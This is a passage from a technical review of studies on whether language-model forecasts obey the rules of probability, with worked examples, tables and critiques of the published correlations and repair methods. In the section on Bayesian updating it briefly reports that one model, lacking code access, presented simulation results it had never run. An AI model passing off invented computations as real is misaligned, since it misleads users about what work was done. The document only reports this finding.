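- In a *linked* set, they all concern the same bin for stock A, combined with each of stock B's four bins. Together they make up one of the single-stock events.
- In a *dispersed* set, each concerns a different bin for stock A, so they don't add up to any event in the set.

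Suppose the model gives stock A a 0.15 chance of a return below −1. In a linked set, its four joint answers for that bin might be 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02, which sum to 0.18. A bettor can sell a fifth of a ticket on each joint event, buy a fifth of a ticket on the single-stock event, and keep a fifth of the 0.03 difference, or 0.006. In a dispersed set, each joint answer only has to be no higher than the answer for its own bin, so all four would pass.

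Linked sets scored about 0.001 higher on average than dispersed sets. Both kinds cover the same 16 joint questions overall, so harder questions can't explain the difference. A linked set includes one more equality, which reveals errors that go undetected in a dispersed set, so the higher score doesn't show that linking events makes the model forecast worse.

For questions about one stock's returns on two days, the difference between linked and dispersed sets was 0.0021. The model gave a probability that the return would fall in a certain bin on one day. This should equal the sum of its probabilities that the return would fall in that bin on both days and that it would do so on that day only. The correction is spread over three answers instead of five, so a discrepancy of a given size produces a higher score. This may explain part of the gap between the two results.

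Andrews and Sarkar also extended the forecasts to three and four days, with joint questions such as whether the stock would rise on every day. Results are hard to compare across these horizons because the introduction to each prompt stated the number of days to consider, and changing that number alone changed the model's answers. Its next-day forecasts were more coherent when the introduction mentioned three days than when it mentioned two. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets with and without joint questions only within the same horizon. All of these experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, so they don't show how much linked events would affect other models.

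### Partitions asked one outcome at a time

Splitting a question into several outcomes can produce much larger errors. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied systems that divide a problem among several language models. One example asked whether the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026 would come from an infrastructure company, a model lab, an applications company or another kind of company. Four models each gave the probability of one outcome, without seeing that the four outcomes covered every possibility, and their probabilities summed to 2.50 instead of 1.

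A bettor who sold a quarter of a $1 ticket on each outcome would take in 62.5 cents and pay out at most 25 cents. The list omits the possibility that no AI startup goes public, but this can't explain the excess because it would make the correct probabilities sum to less than 1.

The pull towards 50% in the noise models can't explain the total of 2.50 either, because four answers of 0.5 would sum to only 2. Support theory could produce 2.50, but only if the models severely neglected the alternatives. If the four kinds of company had equal support, each model would have to count only a fifth of the support for the other three for the answers to average 0.625. A general lean towards "yes" would produce the same total.

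That example is extreme. Kotawala's main experiment used 1,876 sets of questions, based on Paleka and colleagues' negation, "and" and "or" questions and on partitions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question. Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent with one another, then picked a model at random for each question and combined the chosen answers.

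| Relation | Share of combined sets that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Partition | 94% |
| Negation | 66% |
| Or | 43% |
| And | 33% |

These figures mostly show how often different models disagree, not how often one model contradicts itself. Each model's own answers were coherent by construction, so a set could fail only if its answers came from at least two models. For a negation pair, the random draw picks the same model for both questions a quarter of the time, so at most about 75% of pairs could fail. The observed 66% is close to that maximum. The figures also count any deviation as a failure, however small.

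Kotawala measured the size of the error as the straight-line distance from the combined answers to the nearest coherent set. For partitions, it averaged 0.118, which corresponds to a sum about 0.24 away from 1 when there are four outcomes. When Kotawala combined four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of four different models, the average fell to 0.058. Across the four relations, the distance for the repeated runs was between 22% and 60% of the distance for the different models. Somebody who sends each part of a question to a fresh session of the same model will therefore still get incoherent answers, but with smaller errors than a mixture of models would produce.

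Stronger models made smaller errors but did not make them less often. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, 97.8% of the combined partitions were incoherent, and the average distance was 0.072. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning in this test.

Kotawala also tested whether the models went wrong because they couldn't see the other outcomes. For 20 partitions, each model first answered a question about its own outcome alone. It answered again after seeing the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1, and the other models' first answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. It fell for 16 of the partitions and rose for three, and none became fully coherent. The missing list was evidently part of the problem, but the models got the list and each other's answers at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The models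 also revised simultaneously. If all four see a total of 2.50 and each cuts its answer without knowing what the others will do, the new total can also miss 1.

### Parts and wholes

Support theory predicts two steps up in probability, one when a question lists an event's parts and another when people judge the parts separately. The tests by Li and colleagues on Jev and Qwen3.8-27B allow a check of both steps, because three of their ways of asking cover the same event. These are the averages that their published results imply:

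| Way of asking | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not X" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Either Y or Z" | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| "Y" and "Z" asked separately, then added | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

For people, the numbers should rise or stay level from top to bottom. For both systems, they fall at the first step, where the unpacking effect is missing. They rise at the second step, as support theory predicts, by 0.14 for Jev and 0.04 for Qwen.

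Comparing the first row with the last is similar to the experiment on causes of death. Like the people in that experiment, Jev gave the parts a higher total probability than the whole, while Qwen's parts summed to slightly less than its whole. This fits their totals for all three labels, which were above 1 for Jev and below 1 for Qwen. Whether a researcher concludes that models overcount the parts of an event as people do could therefore depend on which of the two models they test.

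The two systems did better on a rule that only sets a limit. If Y is the right label, then "not X" and "either Y or Z" are also true, so neither can be less probable than Y. Jev broke this rule by more than five percentage points in 8.4% of cases and Qwen in 14.5%.

Asking one multiple-choice question avoids impossible totals, since Jev's probabilities for the options then always sum to 1. However, Jev's probability for a label differed by 0.091 on average between the multiple-choice question and separate questions about each label, and Qwen's differed by 0.131. Rescaling the separate answers to sum to 1 left average differences of 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen. Two sets of probabilities for the same three labels can therefore both sum to 1 and still disagree, so summing to 1 is no reason to prefer either set.

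### From conditional forecasts to updated ones

A conditional forecast is also a statement about how a forecaster would react to news. Take the numbers from the expected evidence rule: 0.3 for B, 0.8 for A given B, and 0.2 for A given not B. If A then happens, the probability of B should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) / 0.38 = 0.63

This follows from Bayes' rule. The forecaster multiplies the earlier probability of each possibility, its *prior*, by how likely the new evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each rescaled result is an updated probability, called a *posterior*.

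A model can pass the conditional check and still fail to update in this way. It might estimate the probability of B given A at 0.63, then estimate the probability of B at 0.45 once the prompt reports that A has happened. Such a change isn't always an error, because a real news report usually contains more than the bare fact. A report that a party has won an election, for example, often includes the margin. Researchers can avoid this complication by controlling what evidence the model gets.

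Filbry and colleagues used invented proteins. The model receives a description of several protein types, including the average and spread of a measurable property for each, and then a test result. One published case had four types, equally likely beforehand, and a single result. That result practically ruled out two types and was about 29 times as likely under the third, Xylocorein, as under the fourth, Nebulase.

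| Posterior | Xylocorein | Nebulase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| Gemma-4-31B without reasoning | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Gemma-4-31B with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.033 |

Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein but treated strong evidence as weak. Its answer would have been correct if the result had favoured Xylocorein by less than two to one. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation and got the exact answer, then often rechecked it for thousands of tokens.

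The same pattern held over 40 runs with eight proteins and up to six test results each. All five models that Filbry and colleagues tested without reasoning moved far from the correct posterior after a few results. The three models that could reason came close to it when allowed to reason.

A harder version of the problem has no exact formula, and the usual method is to simulate many random cases on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but could not run code. In one case it described a simulation, reported results as if it had run it, and assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct value for every protein.

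*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gave models everything they needed to work out a conditional probability. The prompt listed past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors large enough to lead to worse decisions when there was at most one feature. With five features, Gemini and Claude did. Some of this error may come from a reasonable difference in assumptions, since the outcome depended only on how many features were present and the prompt didn't say so. The losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers on the assumption that it mattered which features were present.

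In both studies the prompt supplies the numbers, so a model that can do the arithmetic will succeed. Real forecasting questions rarely come with stated likelihoods. A more relevant test is to ask the model for its own priors and likelihoods, apply Bayes' rule to them, and compare the result with the posterior the model states. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, regardless of whether they are accurate.

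Filbry and colleagues ran such a test on the game of 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. After each answer, the model rated how well each candidate animal fitted everything it had learned. In separate queries, it estimated how likely each animal was to produce each answer, and the researchers multiplied these estimates. Without reasoning, the ratings soon diverged from the products. Reasoning brought them much closer for all three models that could use it, and Gemma-4-31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

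The inconsistency made the models do worse in the game. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right animal was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own questions.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with four fixed hypotheses in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, and concluded that language models do not consistently update as Bayes' theorem requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem.

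Question order can affect the result even within a single conversation. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before or after the other questions.

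In at least 99% of sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If no nurse performs surgery, the person who did must be the doctor, and the only coherent posterior is 100%. Claude gave 100% in all 210 sessions where it stated the shares first. When it stated them last, its median posterior was 95%. That may be the more sensible number, since exceptions are always possible in a hospital, but it contradicts the zero Claude went on to give. GPT-4o's posteriors also depended on the order, and so did people's, though less strongly.

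## Whether incoherent forecasts are less accurate

Claude's 95% contradicted its own zero but was arguably a better answer than 100%, so breaking a rule of probability doesn't always make a single answer worse. Over a set of related answers, incoherence always reduces accuracy, but the mathematically guaranteed loss is usually small. Only experiments can show whether incoherent forecasters lose more accuracy than this minimum.

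### The guaranteed loss

For the bill in the opening example, replacing 0.5 and 0.6 with the nearest coherent pair, 0.45 and 0.55, lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 whether or not the bill passes.

The sum of squared errors falls by the same amount in both cases because of the geometry. On a graph of the two answers, the possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum of squared errors is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Coherent pairs lie on the line joining those two points. The shortest path from (0.5, 0.6) to that line meets it at a right angle, at (0.45, 0.55). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving the forecast there reduces its squared distance to either outcome by the squared length of the path, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

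Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any finite list of events, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every outcome. The coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner. A coherent forecast can't be improved this way, because any other forecast does worse in at least one outcome.

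One example is a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that must happen whenever the first does. The two events could be a minister resigning by June and the same minister resigning by December. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.75 for both.

| Sum of squared errors | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 0.205 | 0.125 |
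| Only the second happens | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The guaranteed improvement here is 0.08, again the squared distance between the two forecasts. The improvement in the middle row is much larger.

The theorem holds for the Brier score and for every other continuous *proper scoring rule*, meaning a rule under which forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 0.6 and 0.2425 if they say 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because saying 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47. Predd and colleagues mainly considered rules that score each question separately and add the results. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that need much weaker conditions.

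The market-maker score measures the same guaranteed loss in a different unit. A forecaster's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The trader's profit from moving a price exactly equals the resulting improvement in that score. If a pair of answers has a market-maker score of 0.01, a different pair would have had a total logarithmic score 0.01 higher, whatever happened.

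A negation gap of g is certain to worsen the Brier score by g²/4 per question. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's sample by 0.02. Incoherence alone would worsen a forecaster's score by that much only if the gap were about 0.28 on every pair.

The guarantee also covers only the total squared error on the two questions, not the error on each one. If the bill passes, changing 0.5 to 0.45 raises the squared error on the original question from 0.25 to 0.3025, and the improvement on the negated question makes up for it. On the original question alone, the change reduces the squared error on average only if the bill's true chance of passing is below 0.475.

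### Comparisons between models

Forecasters who contradict themselves could still be much less accurate than the theorem requires, for example if poor knowledge of the subject causes both incoherence and inaccuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested for this link by comparing each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score on questions with known outcomes. Lower scores are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

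The table gives all their correlations. The second column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

| Check | Does 50% pass? | Websites, market-maker score | Websites, frequentist metric | News, market-maker score | News, frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | No | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | No | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
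| But | No | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| And | Yes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | Yes | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Expected evidence | Yes | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| And with or | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Or | Yes | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

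Taken together, the checks track accuracy fairly well on both sets of questions, but individual checks vary a great deal in how well they do so. For example, forecasters with worse negation scores tended to be less accurate on website questions but slightly more accurate on news questions.

Some of this variation must be chance. With at most 15 forecasters, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. The −0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.75 to 0.2, so it may reflect no relationship. These ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if the forecasters were unrelated, although several were the same model with and without written reasoning, and three were sizes of Llama 3.1. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations for single checks, so it probably overstates the link. But the conditional check had high correlations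 in all four columns, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

The average correlation is higher for the three checks that a constant forecast of 50% fails than for the seven that it passes. With the market-maker metric, the averages are 0.70 and 0.03 on news questions, and 0.63 and 0.41 on website questions. The frequentist metric gives the same ordering on both sets.

A model that gives answers closer to 50% when it has little information would produce this pattern. Answering 50% to every question gives a market-maker score of 0.069 on every conditional check, almost seven times the failure threshold, and a poor Brier score of 0.25. The checks that track accuracy best may therefore do so partly because they penalise uninformative answers. Testing this would require comparing forecasters whose answers are equally far from 50%.

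Andrews and Sarkar found an even stronger link in their test on stock returns. They ranked 15 models by coherence and by Brier score, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.91. A model's two ranks typically differed by about two places.

The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The largest average profit per unit stake was about 100 times the smallest, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.1966 and 0.2157. A forecaster who knows nothing about stocks and gives each of the four bins a 25% chance is perfectly coherent, and scores 0.2143 on these 14 questions whatever the stock does. At least one model scored worse than that, and the best model's score was only 0.018 better. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 by coherence but only 32 by accuracy.

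Some of the link may also follow directly from the theorem, since the Brier scores seem to come from the same 14 answers as the profits. Mistral Small 3.2's average profit was 0.199. On a stock-day with that profit, the largest correction any answer needs is also 0.199, and making the answers coherent would be guaranteed to lower the day's Brier score by between 0.003 and 0.04. The 15 models' Brier scores differ by at most 0.019, so the accuracy guaranteed to be lost through incoherence could alone push a very incoherent model well down the ranking. For GPT-OSS-120B, whose average profit was 0.002, this guaranteed loss is at most 0.000004 on a typical day. Incoherence by itself therefore can't explain differences in accuracy among the most coherent models.

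### Common causes

Larger and better-trained models may be better at everything, including probability arithmetic and knowledge of the world. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their correlation. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on website questions and 0.38 on news questions.

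Coherence tracked accuracy more closely than MMLU scores did, at 0.62 or 0.85 against 0.55 on website questions, and at 0.49 or 0.66 against 0.38 on news questions. This couldn't happen if general ability as MMLU measures it were the only thing connecting coherence with accuracy, so coherence seems to provide some information that MMLU scores don't. But MMLU is only a rough measure of ability, and Paleka and colleagues had to match some forecasters with the nearest available score. With so few forecasters, a better measure of ability might account for the whole link between coherence and accuracy.

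Changing a model's coherence directly is a stronger test of whether coherence itself affects accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini more coherent on some checks, its accuracy didn't reliably improve, which is what we would expect if a common cause affected both coherence and accuracy. They also mention a 2023 study in which Raj and colleagues tested models on paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The study found little or no correlation between how consistently the models answered and how often they were right.

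Differences in training cutoff could also distort the comparisons. A model with an earlier cutoff has less information about the months leading up to an event, so a strong model can get a worse Brier score than a weaker one with a later cutoff. This could hide a link between coherence and accuracy, or make one appear if the models with later cutoffs also happened to be more coherent.

In the stock test, several models had training cutoffs later than the returns they were asked to forecast. Any outcomes they had memorised would make them both more accurate and more coherent, which would strengthen the correlation between the two for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. Memorisation can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, because it came out before the first of those returns.

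Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, such as the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, because bad forecasters that were also incoherent would have raised the correlation too easily. This choice worked against their own hypothesis. The published figures therefore describe only forecasters that do better than a constant forecast of 50%.

### Questions within one model

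Both studies compare forecasters with each other, not one model's forecasts on different questions. They therefore don't show someone using a single model whether a forecast about a blockade of Taiwan is less reliable if the model's two answers sum to 1.23 than a forecast whose answers sum to 1. More coherent models could be more accurate overall even if, within each model, the size of the gap didn't help predict which forecasts were wrong.

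In principle, the negation gap reflects only part of a model's error. Suppose a model misjudges an event's probability by the same amount whether it is asked if the event will happen or if it won't, and each wording adds a separate random error. The shared error cancels when the two probabilities are added, so the gap reflects only the separate errors.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 0.20 | 0.05 |
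| Typical separate error for each wording | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Typical negation gap | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Amount added to the Brier score | 0.0425 | 0.025 |

Model 2's gap is three times as large, but its forecasts are better. A gap is a useful warning of inaccuracy to the extent that a model's errors change with the wording. If the errors come from a false assumption, such as that a withdrawn candidate is still running, the answers can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

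A test of this on real forecasts also has to account for how uncertain each forecast is. Jev's negation gap, for example, was much larger for middling answers than for answers near 0 or 1. Middling forecasts also have worse Brier scores even when they are perfectly calibrated, since a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25 and a calibrated forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0475 on average. Large gaps would therefore occur alongside large errors even if the gap didn't help predict error beyond the forecast itself. A fair test would compare questions with similar forecasts but different gaps.

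### Weighting people by their coherence

Researchers have studied the link between coherence and accuracy for longer in people than in language models. In early studies from the 1980s and 1990s, Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that these studies had too few participants to find one. The accuracy score also squared each error, while the coherence score averaged errors that could cancel out, and this mismatch could have hidden a link.

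Mellers and colleagues (2017) describe coherence and accuracy as mostly "loosely coupled" in *How generalizable is good judgment?*. But Collins and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of coherence.

A more practical test is to combine people's forecasts in a weighted average that gives more weight to the more coherent people. If coherence were unrelated to accuracy, this weighting shouldn't improve on a plain average. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) adjusted each person's answers and weighted them in this way, using data from two studies. They report an improvement of up to 30% over a plain average.

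Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from that work, in which 58 psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 general knowledge topics. For example, the four statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Thirty students saw the related statements separated by all the other topics, and 28 saw them one after another.

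Collins and colleagues first replaced each person's answers with the nearest coherent set, so the gains they report come from the weights and not from repairing the answers. They then weighted each person by the distance between the original answers and the coherent set, using one of several formulas. In one formula, the most coherent person gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. Raising these weights to the power of 100 puts almost all the weight on the most coherent person. That version gave the largest reduction in average absolute error, 21.4%, in simulated groups of 100.

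Weighting beat the plain average in all 1,000 simulated groups once the groups had 11 members in the spaced version and 27 in the other. But the groups were all random draws from the same few dozen students, so this consistency is weak evidence of how well the method would work with other people.

Absolute error is also an odd choice for true-or-false questions because it rewards exaggeration. If someone is right to be 70% sure of a statement, saying 1 instead of 0.7 lowers their expected absolute error by 29%, from 0.42 to 0.30, but worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. Collins and colleagues note that the strongest weights often selected answers that were coherent and completely certain, so part of the 21.4% may come from exaggeration. Exaggeration can't explain the whole benefit of coherence weighting, because Karvetski and colleagues originally scored the same kind of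 data with the Brier score.

The most useful result for judging single questions is that weights based on a person's incoherence on the topic itself worked much better than weights based on that person's average incoherence on the other 59 topics. Weights from other topics helped only a little when the statements were spaced apart, and almost not at all when they came one after another. A student's coherence about the Moon landing, for example, was a sign that the student knew about the Moon landing, but only a weak sign of good judgment in general.

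Collins and colleagues explain that this happens because correct answers are always coherent. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong gives him a probability of 1, Aldrin 0, and "one of the two" 1, without thinking about the rules of probability. Someone who is guessing has to remember earlier answers to stay coherent, which is very hard 60 questions later. When the related statements appear side by side, guessers can also make their numbers add up, so coherence no longer distinguishes them from people who know the answer.

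The same reasoning should apply to language models. Asking the questions in separate conversations, like spacing them out, prevents a model from subtracting its first answer from 1, so incoherent answers are more likely to reveal a lack of knowledge. A model can still be certain of the same false answer every time, and Collins and colleagues point out that coherence can't distinguish such false experts from real ones.

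People who answer 50% to everything also pass the negation check. Karvetski and colleagues describe a "fifty–fifty blip", an excess of 0.5 answers from people who mean that they don't know. The best weights came from the rule that the probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin must sum to the probability for "one of the two", and a constant 0.5 breaks this rule. Including the negation rule made the combined answers less accurate. Likewise, in the language-model correlations, the checks that a constant 50% fails predicted accuracy better.

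Coherence can also improve accuracy directly when the right answer has to be calculated. Collins and colleagues reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people learned how common certain genes were in two species of turtle and had to work out other probabilities from those figures. Anyone who applied Bayes' rule correctly was both coherent and right. Weighting answers by coherence reduced the average error by up to 38%, and coherence on one part of the task helped to predict accuracy on another part. But with the most extreme weights, larger groups sometimes did worse than smaller ones. In the raw data, four people had answered 50% to every question, and larger groups were more likely to include one of them and weight that person heavily.

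Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, studied real forecasts rather than general knowledge or turtle genes. They used nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events connected with the 2008 American presidential election. They weighted people by two measures of their likely credibility and adjusted the combined answers to make them coherent. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than those adjusted the same way without weights. Forecasting probably draws on both mechanisms, because a forecaster has to know the facts and combine them correctly.

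### Coherence and calibration

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being coherent, so improving one of these properties may not improve the other. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured both calibration and coherence on factual questions. A model answered each question, and the researchers estimated its confidence in the answer. They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into 20 bands by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers.

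The main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, which answered each question 16 times and gave a probability that each answer was correct. At most one of the different answers to a question can be right, so their probabilities should sum to at most 1. The sums missed 1 by 5.055 on average, so a typical sum was about 6. The model often gave several incompatible answers to the same question and assigned each one a probability close to 1.

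Another way to estimate confidence is to take the share of the 16 answers that agree. If 12 name the same city, the confidence in that city is 75%. These shares always sum to 1, and they were much better calibrated than the written probabilities, with an error of 0.251 against 0.778.

The written probabilities came closer than the shares to satisfying another coherence rule, even though their calibration error was far larger. The rule applies to questions that need two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second. The written probabilities missed this by 0.060 on average, and the shares by 0.257. But a model that always writes a probability close to 1 satisfies the rule automatically, because 1 × 1 = 1.

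Matta and colleagues then looked at changes that reduced the calibration error of the shares:

| Change | Calibration error | Average miss on the two-step rule | Difference in confidence between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step | 0.271 → 0.212 | 0.244 → 0.144 | 0.498 → 0.488 |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 further on human preferences | 0.365 → 0.325 | 15% worse | not reported |
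| Using 16 answers per question instead of 4, for six models | 0.436 → 0.339 | not reported | 0.438 → 0.508 |

Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved agreement with the two-step rule and preference training made it worse, although the paper's abstract states that common methods of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged. The preference-trained model had lower calibration error than before, but it was no better than chance at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones.

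Two of Matta and colleagues' coherence measures depend partly on the model's factual accuracy. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that Claire directed a film and a 100% probability that she was born in France. The real director is Marta, and the model splits her birthplace evenly between Spain and Portugal. Asked where the film's director was born, it gives France 90%. When the question names Marta as the director, its top answer gets 50%. These probabilities are coherent, because the second question corrects the model's error about who directed the film. Matta and colleagues would count the drop as a violation, since they assume that supplying the first answer, here the director's name, can only make the question easier. They found such drops on 31% of questions.

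The two-step rule has the same problem, because it is applied with the model's confidence in the *correct* first answer. For this model that confidence is 10%, so the rule requires 10% × 50%, or 5%, but the model coherently gives 90%. If step-by-step reasoning helped Llama 3 8B get more of the first steps right, its score on the two-step rule would have improved even if its coherence hadn't.

A correct answer of "I don't know" can also look like a violation. The results for Llama 3.2 3B imply that it gave every answer a probability of 0 and that every answer was wrong. Its calibration error was therefore zero. Matta and colleagues record the largest deviation that a sum of 0 can produce, but giving every answer 0 was coherent because the true answer was not among them.

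The comparison between paraphrases is the cleanest of the tests because it doesn't need the correct answers. In a test on only 35 facts, Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell by 22% when it reasoned step by step, but its confidence still differed between paraphrases by almost as much as before.

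## Whether repairing incoherence improves forecasts

If incoherence causes errors and doesn't merely accompany them, repairing it should make forecasts more accurate. The dominance theorem guarantees some gain in the total score over a set of related questions, but the gain may be tiny, and the forecast for the question someone asked may not improve.

### ArbitrageForecaster

The trade behind the market-maker score already contains a repair, since the trader moves incoherent prices to coherent ones. In the bill example, the trader moves 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.449 and 0.551. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that uses the new prices as forecasts:

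1. It takes a question and generates the related questions for one check, such as the negation.
2. It puts each question to a base model in a separate query.
3. It finds the trade with the largest guaranteed profit and notes the prices at which the trade ends.
4. It returns the new price of the original question as its forecast.

Asked whether the bill will pass, the system would answer 0.449 instead of 0.5.

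The system's forecasts can still be incoherent because it handles each question separately. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a base model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the system combines the first two answers and returns about 0.55. For the paraphrase, it combines the second and third and returns about 0.65, so the two forecasts are as far apart as before. A second round uses the repaired system as the base model, combining 0.55 and 0.65 to return about 0.60 for the original question. Unless the system reuses earlier answers, each round doubles the number of base forecasts needed for one answer, so four rounds require 16 base forecasts.

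Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds of repair with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. Repairing forecasts on a check made them more coherent on that check, and further rounds increased the gain. Coherence improved most on negation, then on paraphrases, then on expected evidence. Repairing on negation and paraphrases together improved coherence on both. But repair did not reliably make forecasts more coherent on other checks, or more accurate. The high cost limited the experiment to a few set-ups, and the researchers describe the runs as preliminary.

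Repairing a negation pair roughly averages the two probabilities it implies for the event, which makes the missing gain in accuracy less surprising. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the two wordings, but not errors they share. If the wordings share an error of 0.20 and each has a separate error of 0.05, averaging lowers the errors' contribution to the Brier score only from 0.0425 to 0.0413. If the shared error is 0.05 and the separate errors are 0.15, the contribution falls from 0.025 to 0.0138. Averaging can also make the forecast worse than the original if the model handles the negated question much less well.

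### Projection

*Projection* replaces a set of incoherent probabilities with the coherent set that has the smallest sum of squared changes. For a negation pair, it moves both answers by half the gap between their sum and 1. For a partition whose total exceeds 1, it subtracts the same amount from every outcome unless that would push one below zero. For example, if three candidates have chances of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.02, the total is 1.22. Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each would make the third candidate's probability negative, so projection sets it to 0 and the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each number by 1.22 would instead give 0.57, 0.41 and 0.02, which is also coherent. The guarantee for projection covers only the Brier score. Under a logarithmic score, the forecast of 0 would bring an infinite loss if the third candidate won.

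Kotawala tested projection on the sets of answers mixed from four models, using questions with known outcomes. In this test, projection repaired only disagreements between the models.

| Relation | Change in Brier score after projection |
|---|---|
| Negation | −0.0137 |
| And | −0.0076 |
| Partition | −0.0048 |
| Or | +0.0027 |

The first three improvements are far too consistent to be due to chance. The small rise for "or" is compatible with no change (p = 0.07).

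Projection helps on average if the true probabilities obey the rule it enforces, but it can hurt if the recorded outcomes break that rule. For example, a model might give 0.9 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.5 to "A or B". Since "A or B" must be at least as likely as A, projection changes the three answers to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.7. If A happens and B doesn't, the total squared error falls from 0.27 to 0.19. But if somebody wrongly records "A or B" as No, the total rises from 0.27 to 0.59.

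Kotawala attributes the result on "or" questions to a few errors of this kind. The theorem supports that explanation better than the p-value does. If the score covers every question in a set and the outcomes obey the rule, projection can't raise the total squared error. Any set whose score got worse must therefore contain a faulty question or outcome.

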